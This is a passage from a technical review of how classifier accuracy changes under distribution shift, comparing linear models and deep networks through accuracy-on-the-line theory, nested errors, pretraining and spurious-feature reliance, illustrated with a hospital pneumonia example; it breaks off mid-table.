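Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple case. Suppose that ill and healthy patients are equally common, and that each group's records form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The clouds are centred on μ and −μ, and have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

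acc = Φ( θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves the fraction, which is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations.

Now let the shift change the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the standard deviation to γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(α/γ) · probit(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

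The part with α/γ is the same for every model and gives a line with that slope. The rest depends on how far the model's weights point along Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this part almost vanishes. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most

(β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

The slope would be 0.7 if the two clouds moved 30% closer together without changing their spread. Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 dimensions and β = 0.5. Logistic and ridge regression fell on the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

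The bound is tighter when the data have more dimensions. With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and a probability of 95%, a model that should score 87.5% after the shift will be within about 0.1 points of that if the data have 100,000 dimensions. With the ten or so columns of a hospital record, the bound allows anything from 76% to 94%. A close linear fit between accuracy before and after the shift on images therefore doesn't give us reason to expect one on tables.

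The theorem also requires θ to be independent of Δ. A classifier trained only on the original data meets this condition if the direction of the shift is random. The condition fails if an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the model, or if extra training data contain information about the shift.

Another theory extends the idea to models with non-linear features. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, begin with ordinary linear regression on m examples with n features. If the true relationship is linear and the labels contain random noise of variance v, the expected squared error after a covariate shift is

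v · n/(m − n − 1) · average of (rᵢ/λᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along their i-th principal direction, and rᵢ is the variance of the new inputs along the same direction. Suppose half the directions have variance 2 in training and half have 0.5, and the new data swap them. The average of rᵢ/λᵢ rises from 1 to 2.125, so the error more than doubles. The error grows because the new inputs vary mostly in directions where the training inputs varied less, and the model learned less precise weights for those directions.

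For random features models, out-of-distribution (OOD) error is provably an exact linear function of in-distribution (ID) error as the number of features grows. The slope is at least 1 if the shift is harder, meaning that it moves variation towards directions that were rare in training, and at most 1 if it does the opposite. Under a harder shift, adding features never widens the gap between ID and OOD error.

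These results assume Gaussian inputs, no ridge penalty, the same total input variance before and after the shift, and more random features than training examples. With fewer features than examples, the relationship is no longer linear. The results also relate squared errors rather than probit accuracies, so the trend resembles the pattern on CIFAR-10 but doesn't fully explain it. Still, random features models don't learn their features, so a linear trend can occur without feature learning. An alternative explanation for the trend is that the errors of better models are mostly a subset of those of weaker models.

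### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, networks and random features models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The R² between ID accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital was only 0.40. Averaging each model over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so randomness in training doesn't explain the scatter. When Miller and colleagues varied the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining between hospitals, R² rose to 0.77, and averaging over ten runs then raised it to 0.95.

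The test set may be partly responsible for the scatter. Its 85,054 image patches come from just ten slides at one hospital, so a model that handles one slide badly gets thousands of patches wrong. Miller and colleagues imitated this with pictures of cats and aeroplanes, filling a test set of 10,000 images with altered copies of a limited number of originals. R² was 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with many. A hospital that tests its models on 5,000 records from two wards could see a similar scatter and mistake it for a difference between linear and deep models.

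Random pixel noise weakens the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and noisy images for another reason: its covariance can differ from that of the images. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, R² was 0.44. When they added noise with the same covariance as the images, so that it was strongest where the images varied most, R² was 0.93.

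Two linear models that are equally accurate can lose different amounts of accuracy when the same noise is added to their inputs. Suppose one blood value averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and another averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear model that uses either value alone is 84% accurate. If the laboratory's equipment then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both values, the accuracy of the model that uses the first value falls to 81%, and that of the model that uses the second falls to 58%. If the noise were proportional to each value's standard deviation, both models would lose the same amount of accuracy.

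This failure depends on which features a model relies on, and two linear models can differ in it as easily as a linear model and a network can. In a theoretical setting of this kind, Miller and colleagues found that a ridge penalty makes linear models more robust, but on CIFAR-10.2 it only moved them along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data.

A network's accuracy on clean images can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on noisy ones. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) pruned 50% to 95% of the weights from networks of three designs, and for each design fitted a line relating accuracy on clean images to accuracy on altered ones. With a standard pruning method, R² averaged 0.96 for brightened images and 0.16 for images with Gaussian noise. With a method that prunes a network at its random starting weights, the average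 slope under noise was negative, so networks that were better on clean images tended to be worse on noisy ones. The researchers also measured properties such as how sharply a network's output changes with its input, and found none that consistently predicted out-of-distribution accuracy best.

The most serious exceptions arise when the shift targets something that training rewarded. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each average 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 1. After the shift, the spurious feature averages 0 in both groups. Three linear models give the core feature a weight of 1 but differ in their weight on the spurious one:

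| Weight on the spurious feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 81% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |

Here, accuracy after the shift falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, so the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is the worst one after the shift. The theorem doesn't apply because the shift isn't in a random direction. Wrong labels in the training data can also produce a downward trend.

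A benchmark is a poor test of reliance on spurious features if accuracy on the shifted data rises in a neat line with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If models had gained ID accuracy by relying on such features, and the shift had hurt those models most, the line would have been flatter, messier or reversed. Linear models and neural networks can fall on the same line on CIFAR-10.1 and still differ greatly in how much they rely on a spurious feature in other datasets.

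### When a shift helps one model and hurts another

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, compared linear models and networks that fit their training data exactly. When a linear model has more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data, and they study the set with the smallest total size. Its inputs have k strong directions, which carry most of the variation, and a great many weak ones. Under their conditions, the error that comes from noisy labels is roughly

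k/n + n/R

where n is the number of training examples and R is an effective count of the weak directions. If a shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by α and that of the weak ones by β, the error becomes roughly

α · k/n + β · n/R

With k = 10, n = 1,000 and R = 10,000, the error before the shift is 0.11. Doubling the variance in the weak directions raises it to 0.21, and halving that variance reduces it to 0.06, so a shift can improve predictions. The model fits much of the noise in its labels with small weights on the weak directions, and these weights add less error when the inputs vary less in those directions. With R = 1,000,000, the noise is spread so thinly that neither change has much effect.

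Blurring an image mostly removes fine detail, which belongs to the weak directions. Pixel noise adds fine detail. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the linear models became more accurate on blurred images and less accurate on noisy ones, as the formula predicts.

Mallinar and colleagues then trained three-layer networks on 200 synthetic examples. With 2,000 input features, the networks behaved like the linear models, and a shift that was expected to reduce their error did so. With 20 input features, both kinds of shift increased the error, although the one expected to be harmful increased it more. Making the hidden layers four times wider changed neither result. ResNets that fitted CIFAR-10 exactly behaved like the networks with 20 input features, in that blurring the images made them less accurate.

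Linear models and ordinary networks clearly respond differently to this shift, but depth may not be the reason. The linear models were trained on at most a few thousand images of about 3,000 numbers each, while a ResNet can train on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The results on synthetic data suggest that the ratio of features to examples matters more than the number of parameters. To isolate the effect of depth, both models would need to be trained on the same two classes and the same number of images.

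The difference is also compatible with a shared linear trend. If the line is flat enough, a shift can make weak models more accurate while strong models on the same line lose accuracy.

### What pretraining repairs

Linear models can rise above the line if they get better features. On CIFAR-10, linear models trained on pixels had followed the line, but when Miller and colleagues fitted linear models to CLIP's features, the models landed above it. On satellite images, such models stayed close to the line for that data. This may be because CLIP learned from web images, which show the objects in CIFAR-10 far more often than land seen from above.

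The effect of pretraining on ImageNet depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, fine-tuned networks were more accurate than networks without pretraining, but both followed the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the changed data. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, explain much of this variation with a theorem about logistic regression. The gradient of its loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can only move the weights in directions that the training inputs span. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

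final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input)

where w* depends only on the training data.

Suppose the hospital's table has a column that is 1 for children and 0 for adults, and all its past patients were adults. The gradient for that column's weight is always zero, so training never changes the weight. If training started from random weights, predictions for children will depend on an arbitrary weight when the new ward opens, whereas starting from weights learned at a hospital that treats children would keep a sensible value. Training does change the weight on the portable X-ray machine, because past patients had both kinds of X-ray. Unless the machine's column is an exact weighted sum of other columns, training ends with the same weight on it wherever it starts, so pretraining can't remove the bias.

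The theorem doesn't cover networks, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on vision transformers, a type of image network. They created four shifts from ImageNet. Two introduced something new at test time, either a random colour tint or upside-down images. The other two only changed how often familiar things occurred. In one, a tint that had gone with the label in training no longer did, and in the other, some classes became more common. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to unseen tints and upside-down images, and almost none to the other two shifts.

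In a comparison of 55 pretrained models with 78 models trained only on ImageNet, the pattern partly held for natural shifts. Some of the pretrained models had high effective robustness on sketches, and the advantage was larger for sketches that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than for those that could have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, whose images all look much like ImageNet's, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

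A biased dataset therefore needs a different fix. On satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with retraining the last layer on data balanced across world regions. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them gave a more robust model than using either alone.

They then fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness, but fine-tuning on just 64 images did better. All 64 showed women, and each original photograph had a copy edited to change only the hair colour, so nothing else predicted the label. Pretraining helped the model apply what it had learned to photographs of men.

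Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge a complication to this rule. Other researchers working on language found that pretraining does help with spurious correlations when the training data contain a few counterexamples, because pretrained models generalise better from them. In the hospital's case, a pretrained network might learn more from a few healthy patients with portable X-rays than a network that starts from random weights would.

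These experiments come closer than any other evidence on accuracy losses to identifying a shared cause. A theorem about logistic regression predicted which failures a change in the starting weights would repair, and the prediction largely held for networks. The cause is that data can't determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike any they contain. This is true of nearly every kind of model, so it doesn't show that linear models and networks behave in the same way on those inputs.

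### What a shared line is evidence of

The line relating models' accuracy on one dataset to their accuracy on another depends on the datasets as well as the models. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on either, so training should not have favoured either dataset. The networks still did worse on CIFAR-10.2, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual loss therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part seems to come from the new images being harder for current models. Humans do about equally well on both sets. A linear model and a network could both lose accuracy on the harder images without sharing a particular defect.

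If two kinds of model fall on the same line when accuracy on shifted data is plotted against in-distribution (ID) accuracy, that is good evidence that the accuracy they lose under that shift is related to their ID accuracy in the same way. They may still get different images wrong, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

Even when linear models and networks lie on exactly the same line, weak linear models are too close together in accuracy, and too far from the network, to predict its OOD accuracy well. Suppose a hospital tests two logistic regressions on new data and draws a line through their results to forecast its network's accuracy. Their ID accuracies are 65% and 70%, and the true slope is 0.7, so their OOD accuracies are 60.6% and 64.3%. If the hospital overestimates one OOD accuracy by a point and underestimates the other by a point, its forecast for a network with 95% ID accuracy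 could be as low as 76% or as high as 95%, depending on which one it overestimates. The correct figure is 87.5%.

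## Whether the two kinds of model err on the same examples

On images, a deep network usually gets right most of the examples that a linear model gets right, and many more. The linear model therefore gets wrong most of the examples that the network gets wrong, along with many others. Few studies compare the two directly. Most of the evidence compares networks with one another, or with models that only resemble ordinary linear models.

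### Nested errors and the linear trend

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) derive the linear trend from a condition on individual examples. For any two models, they define the dominance probability as the share of examples that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If this probability is zero for every pair, each model's errors are a subset of those of any less accurate model.

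Suppose the hospital has three models with nested errors and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Its patients then fall into four groups, whose sizes change when the patients change:

| Models that diagnose the patient correctly | Before the shift | After the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 60% | 50% |
| Only the better two | 10% | 8% |
| Only the best | 10% | 12% |
| None | 20% | 30% |

The accuracy gap between the weakest model and the middle one is the share of cases that only the better two diagnose correctly, and the gap between the middle model and the best is the share that only the best diagnoses correctly. If the shift multiplied both shares by the same factor, the gaps would stay in proportion and the models would lie on a straight line. Here the first share shrinks by a fifth and the second grows by a fifth, so the accuracies become 50%, 58% and 70%. The middle model is only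 2 points below the line between the other two.

In general, let a and b be the two gaps before the shift. If the errors stay nested and neither group grows or shrinks by more than a fraction δ, the middle model's distance from the line is at most

δ · 2ab/(a + b)

With δ = 0.2 and gaps of 10 points, that is 2 points.

Neither nested errors nor a small shift is enough on its own to put the models' accuracies on a line. With nested errors but a large shift, the same three models could go to 50%, 90% and 90% if the group that only the better two get right grew to 40% and the group that only the best gets right disappeared. Mania and Sra construct three models with the same starting accuracies but independent errors, and apply a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The accuracies become about 65%, 57% and 83%, which puts the middle model 16 points from the line. Nested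 errors would have kept it within 5.5 points.

The dominance probability of two models is the probability that the less accurate one classifies an example correctly and the more accurate one gets it wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. Among 30 CIFAR-10 models, it was below 8% for every pair. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made independent errors, it would be 18%.

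Almost all of these models were deep networks. The only exceptions Mania and Sra name are three models that use Fisher vectors, an older way of describing images. They left one of the three out of the main analysis because it made the two datasets look much further apart, although it didn't violate the nesting condition.

Linear models and networks can both follow the linear trend without their errors being nested. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian example, two linear models with perpendicular weights fall on the same line but make independent errors. A low dominance probability can also be misleading when the models' accuracies are far apart. If a linear model is 40% accurate and a network 95%, independent errors would give a dominance probability of just 2%. Dominance probability therefore has to be compared with the value expected by chance, as agreement is in kappa.

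### Networks that start out close to a linear model

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for training networks, adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier accounts for at each point in training.

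They use mutual information, I(F; Y), which is the amount of information that the network's prediction F gives about the label Y. With two equally common classes, it ranges from 0 bits for guessing to 1 bit for perfect predictions. I(F; Y | L) is what F adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction L. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier accounts for:

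μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four two-class tasks. One separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, two divided CIFAR-10's classes into two sets, and one was synthetic. The best linear classifiers were 58% to 87% accurate. When each network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 74% to 80% of the network's performance. A classifier that performed equally well but made its errors at random would have accounted for 2% to 52%, depending on the task.

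This control rules out coincidence, but not the possibility that some images are easy for any classifier. A decision tree with the same accuracy would have been a more informative control. On one CIFAR-10 task, several linear classifiers did equally well, so the researchers chose one by fitting it to the network's predictions, which biases the figure upward.

As training continued, the networks became more accurate than any linear classifier, but μ levelled off instead of falling, even after the networks had fitted every training example. I(L; Y | F) was also close to zero, meaning that the linear classifier's prediction added almost no information about the label beyond what the network's prediction gave.

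If I(L; Y | F) is exactly zero, the linear classifier is equally likely to agree with the network whether the network is right or wrong. Suppose the hospital's regression is 75% accurate and its network 95%, and that each does equally well on ill and healthy patients, who are equally common. The two models must then agree on 78% of patients. Because this rate is the same when the network is wrong, the regression also misdiagnoses 78% of the patients the network misdiagnoses, compared with 25% of patients overall.

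However, a value close to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because I(L; Y | F) would be only 0.04 bits even if these two models made independent errors, compared with the 0.19 bits that the regression's prediction gives on its own. The measurement is most convincing early in training, when the network is no more accurate than the linear classifier.

The same pattern appeared with classifiers more complex than linear ones. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet, networks with two, four and six layers accounted for 68% to 72% of its performance at the corresponding stage, compared with 20% to 40% for random controls. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) supports the idea that networks learn in stages by proving a version of it for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions.

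A neural network is nonlinear even early in training. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network on synthetic data that varied almost entirely in one direction. After a few hundred steps, its predictions on those data closely matched a linear classifier's, but its decision boundary was strongly curved elsewhere. Two models can therefore make the same errors on typical examples and still disagree on unusual ones.

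### The order in which models learn examples

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained many copies of the same network and recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly at each stage of training. With 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share was close to 0 or 1 for most images, so the copies had learned the same images by the same stage. If they had learned independently, the share for most images would have been close to the copies' average accuracy.

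Averaging an image's share over all of training gives a score that is higher for images the networks learn earlier. Scores correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 copies and at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design. They correlated at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, even though AlexNet's error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%.

The paper's closest test of a linear model used 100 copies of a convolutional network with every non-linear operation removed, trained on photographs of five kinds of small mammal. These linear networks averaged 43% accuracy, and ordinary ones 56%. The ordinary networks first learned roughly the same images as the linear ones, then learned others. This supports the view that the ordinary networks' errors are mostly a subset of the linear networks' errors, but the test set had only 500 images. The linear networks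 also finished learning too quickly to give a meaningful correlation to compare with the ImageNet figures.

AdaBoost learned images in a different order from the networks. This method adds simple classifiers one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Hacohen and colleagues used it to combine up to 100 linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. The networks learned most of the images that AdaBoost learned, but the correlation between the two learning orders was only 0.35. When AdaBoost received features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, its accuracy rose sharply and the correlation fell to 0.05.

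Hacohen and colleagues conclude that the data alone don't determine the order in which models learn examples. That seems right, but the low correlation may come more from the way AdaBoost reweights examples than from its use of linear classifiers. They didn't test ordinary logistic regression or a forest of trees. For a hospital, the final errors matter more than the order of learning, and the overlap was larger for final errors.

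Copies of the same network don't always learn examples in the same order. When trained to separate two overlapping Gaussian clouds, the copies learned the examples in different orders, although the best classifier for that task is linear. The same happened when the researchers labeled photographs at random. A common order therefore seems to require real structure in the data, such as some images being much more typical of their class than others.

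### Images that better networks get wrong

If the models' errors were exactly nested, a more accurate model would never fail on an example that a weaker one gets right. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, looked for exceptions by tracking accuracy on individual images as networks improved overall. Accuracy rose in step with overall accuracy on many images but fell on some. For example, one photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contained a football, which only the better networks recognised, and this made them less likely to predict the label.

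An ambiguous label explains that case, so Kaplun and colleagues built a dataset designed to exclude ambiguous and mislabelled images. They started with the CINIC-10 images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. From each of the ten classes, they took the 100 images on which ResNet-18's accuracy fell most as its overall accuracy rose. As standard networks improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the images, showed the same decline.

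These images are the most extreme in a much larger collection, so they don't conflict with Mania and Sra's finding that exceptions to nesting are usually a few per cent of examples. They do show that the exceptions aren't all random, since networks of different designs misclassify the same images that less accurate models get right.

Pretraining on ImageNet removed the effect, and the pretrained networks improved on these images as they improved on CIFAR-10. In general, pretraining affected how a network's predictions developed much more than its design did.

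### Direct measurements

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) make a rare comparison of linear models, trees and networks on the same data. They trained six models on 16,512 rows of Californian house prices and correlated the models' errors on another 4,128. All the correlations were positive. Linear regression's errors correlated strongly with those of two small neural networks with one and two hidden layers. Random forests, boosted trees and a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each feature, formed another strongly correlated group.

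On this table, linear regression's errors were more like those of a neural network than those of a forest of decision trees. But Li and colleagues didn't tune the models for accuracy. If the networks were undertrained, they may still have been in the nearly linear phase of training that Nakkiran and colleagues describe.

Strong correlations between models' errors are also easy to get when the models predict a quantity. House prices depend partly on things that aren't in the data, which add the same unpredictable amount to every model's error on a given house. If this shared part makes up 70% of each model's squared error and the rest is unrelated between models, the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Li and colleagues call correlations above that level strong. The differences in correlation between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the overall level.

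On CIFAR-10, logistic regression's errors correlated weakly to moderately with those of every other model. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated highly with each other but only weakly with those of the other models, including the networks without convolutions. Built-in assumptions about images seem to have mattered more than whether a model was a neural network. These results are weak evidence about modern deep networks, because they come from 2,000 training images and 500 test images, and the largest of these networks had two hidden layers.

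Other recent measurements don't include a linear model, but one from finance shows how easy it is to misread overlap. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares language models using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of examples both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. On one task, it gives a baseline of about 0.13, the overlap that independent errors would produce.

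*Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data* (2026) compares XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with a small model designed for an optical computer. On 190,607 mortgage records, XGBoost was 97.9% accurate and the optical model about 94.6%. The Jaccard overlap between their errors was 0.351. At these accuracies, the overlap would be about 0.015 if the errors were independent and 0.39 if the optical model got every one of XGBoost's errors wrong too. It got roughly nine-tenths of them wrong. A majority vote didn't improve on XGBoost alone because, for every record that only the optical model got right, there were 16 that only XGBoost got right.

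Deep models with a common origin can be even more alike. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, at least about double the baseline rates. For two Llama models, one built on the other, the figure was 97%. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often the models fail on the same questions.

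### Hard cases, wrong labels and shared biases

If two patients have identical records but only one has pneumonia, every model must get one of them wrong. Some shared errors are of this kind, and only better measurements would remove them. Others come from wrong labels in the test set, and correcting the labels removes them. The rest come from a shared bias, where both models prefer the same misleading pattern when the data would support a better one. Only shared biases are evidence that linear models and networks learn in a similar way.

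The mortgage experiment comes close to isolating hard cases. When the researchers reduced each feature to yes-or-no values, the Jaccard overlap between the two models' errors rose from 0.351 to 0.834. Coarser features make more records indistinguishable, so the models have to fail on the same ones. Some of the rise may also come from a smaller gap in accuracy between the models, which raises the maximum possible overlap.

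Agreement between models' predictions is not enough to show that their errors fall on inherently hard examples, though researchers sometimes infer this. If two models are each 95% accurate on two equally common classes and err independently, their predictions have a correlation of 0.81. *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.84 between different models' predictions and interpreted them as a sign that the models are close to the limit set by the data and labels. All of those models were built from decision trees, so they could also share a bias.

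Kaplun and colleagues' 1,000 images give the clearest evidence that networks trained from scratch share a bias. Weaker networks classify many of them correctly, so the images aren't inherently hard, and the CLIP filter should have removed most wrong labels. Yet ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 both get worse on them. Kaplun and colleagues didn't test whether linear models have this bias too.

None of these studies separates all three causes for a linear model and a deep network. Mania and Sra say they don't know whether the training data, the type of model or something else makes models' errors so similar.

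The hospital could learn more by adding boosted trees, bringing all three models to the same accuracy, asking a doctor to recheck the labels, and calculating kappa for each pair of models. If all three kappas were high and about equal, hard cases would be the likely reason for the shared errors. If the regression and the network shared more errors with each other than either did with the trees, that would suggest a bias the trees lack. The house-price results look like the second pattern, but the cause is uncertain because the models' accuracies weren't matched.

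## Reliance on features that stop predicting

A linear model can have the best possible weights for its training data and still fail badly when a spurious feature reverses. Suppose the hospital rescales two of its measurements so that each averages μ in ill patients and −μ in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The core feature, lack of oxygen in the blood, has a μ of 1.28 and gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients on its own. The spurious feature, how soon staff X-rayed the patient, has a μ of 1.04 and is right for 85%, because staff X-ray the sickest patients first. The two groups are equally common, and within each group the features vary independently.

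If the measurements are Gaussian, the log-odds of pneumonia are exactly

2μ_c x_c + 2μ_s x_s

where c stands for the core feature and s for the spurious one. This is a logistic regression with weights of 2.56 and 2.07, and no other model can be more accurate on these patients. Its accuracy is

Φ(√(μ_c² + μ_s²)) = Φ(1.648) = 95.0%

Now suppose the hospital starts to X-ray the healthiest-looking patients first, so that they can go home, and the link between timing and illness reverses. Accuracy falls to

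Φ((μ_c² − μ_s²) / √(μ_c² + μ_s²)) = Φ(0.345) = 63.5%

The core feature alone would still have been 90% accurate. Even if timing had merely stopped predicting illness, the regression's accuracy would have fallen to 84%.

This failure doesn't require a deep network. A network trained on enough of the same records would learn nearly the same decision boundary as the linear model, because that boundary is the best one for the training data. It would then lose the same accuracy on the same patients. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural, and switching to another kind of model doesn't fix them. The hospital has to drop the column or collect records in which timing doesn't predict illness.

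### When the core feature would have been enough

In many tasks, a spurious feature adds no information beyond what the core features provide. A bird's body is enough to tell whether it is a waterbird, yet image models still rely on the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied linear classifiers to find out why. They made the task as easy as possible by using core features that predict the label perfectly and a spurious feature that takes only two values and is independent of the core features within each class.

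Their explanation starts with the case where a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always reduces it further. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, but their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. These weights define the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the closest examples.

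If every ill patient had a core value of 1 and every healthy one −1, the maximum-margin classifier would ignore the portable X-ray machine. Real patients include borderline cases. Suppose the machine (coded as 1 if used and −1 if not) matches the diagnosis for thousands of patients, and the most borderline of them has a core value of 0.25. It fails to match for only a few, and the most borderline of those has a core value of 1, since a small group is less likely to include a very borderline case. The smallest weights then satisfy

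0.25 w_c + w_s = 1 and w_c − w_s = 1

which gives w_c = 1.6 and w_s = 0.6. Without the machine, w_c would have to be 4, so using the machine more than halves the overall size of the weights, from 4 to 1.7. But an ill patient with a core value of 0.25 who gets an ordinary X-ray now scores 1.6 × 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model misses the pneumonia. The core feature alone would have classified everyone correctly.

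Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let M be the size of the smallest weights that separate all the training examples by core features alone, and m the size needed for the exceptions alone. For a spurious feature of ±1, they prove that

1 − 2√(m/M) ≤ w_s ≤ M/m − 1

In the example, M is 4 and m is 1, so w_s must be between 0 and 3. As exceptions become rarer, m/M shrinks and the lower bound approaches 1. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the weights needed grew with the number of training examples, as they must for the argument to hold.

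Training can leave some reliance on a spurious feature even without a geometric skew. In its first steps, gradient descent gives the feature a weight proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the feature matches the label. Once the model classifies everything correctly, the gradients become tiny, and the spurious feature's contribution relative to that of the core features shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving this ratio requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

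Nagarajan and colleagues then isolated this second effect in networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one where the feature didn't match. In a second version of the dataset, they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplication adds no new data points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. A fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature when trained on the version with duplicates. The experiment changed only the factor responsible for this effect in the theory of linear models, so it is good evidence of a shared cause.

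A linear model can fail even more badly than this. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained one on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a core feature equal to the label, one was a shortcut of ±10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model was right on less than 40% of the test data, though it could have been right every time by using the core feature alone.

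The model had used the shortcut for the training examples it fitted and had memorised the exceptions from the noise. This keeps the weights small for two reasons. First, the shortcut's values are ten times as large as the core feature's, so it needs only a tenth of the weight. Second, each example's pattern across the 298 noise columns is nearly unique. If the noise weights are the sum of ten exceptions' patterns, with signs to match their labels, they add about 298 to each exception's score in the right direction. They move any other example's score by only about 55, in a random direction. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut's scale is large enough and there are enough noise columns. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples.

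A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, whereas one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to the majority than to the exceptions. The researchers therefore changed the loss to discourage large margins. With one such loss, the linear model reached near-perfect test accuracy.

The same idea helped deep networks. Waterbirds contains bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.8%, and four versions of the new loss gave between 75.9% and 80.5%. On hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages over only two seeds. Tuning matters here too, since the result of ordinary training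 on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay.

### Reliance beyond the best classifier

The regression in the opening example relies on a spurious feature and is still the best classifier for its training data. To find out whether a model relies on such a feature more than the data justify, its reliance has to be compared with the best classifier's. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the difference shortcut bias. They feed the model an even grid of 900 combinations of the two features, record each decision ŷ as 1 or −1, and compute what amounts to

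reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(x_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(x_c)|

A model that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1, and one that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the best classifier, which is about −0.35 for the hospital's two measurements. Here are three linear classifiers for those data:

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the reversal | Shortcut bias |
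| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% | −0.65 |
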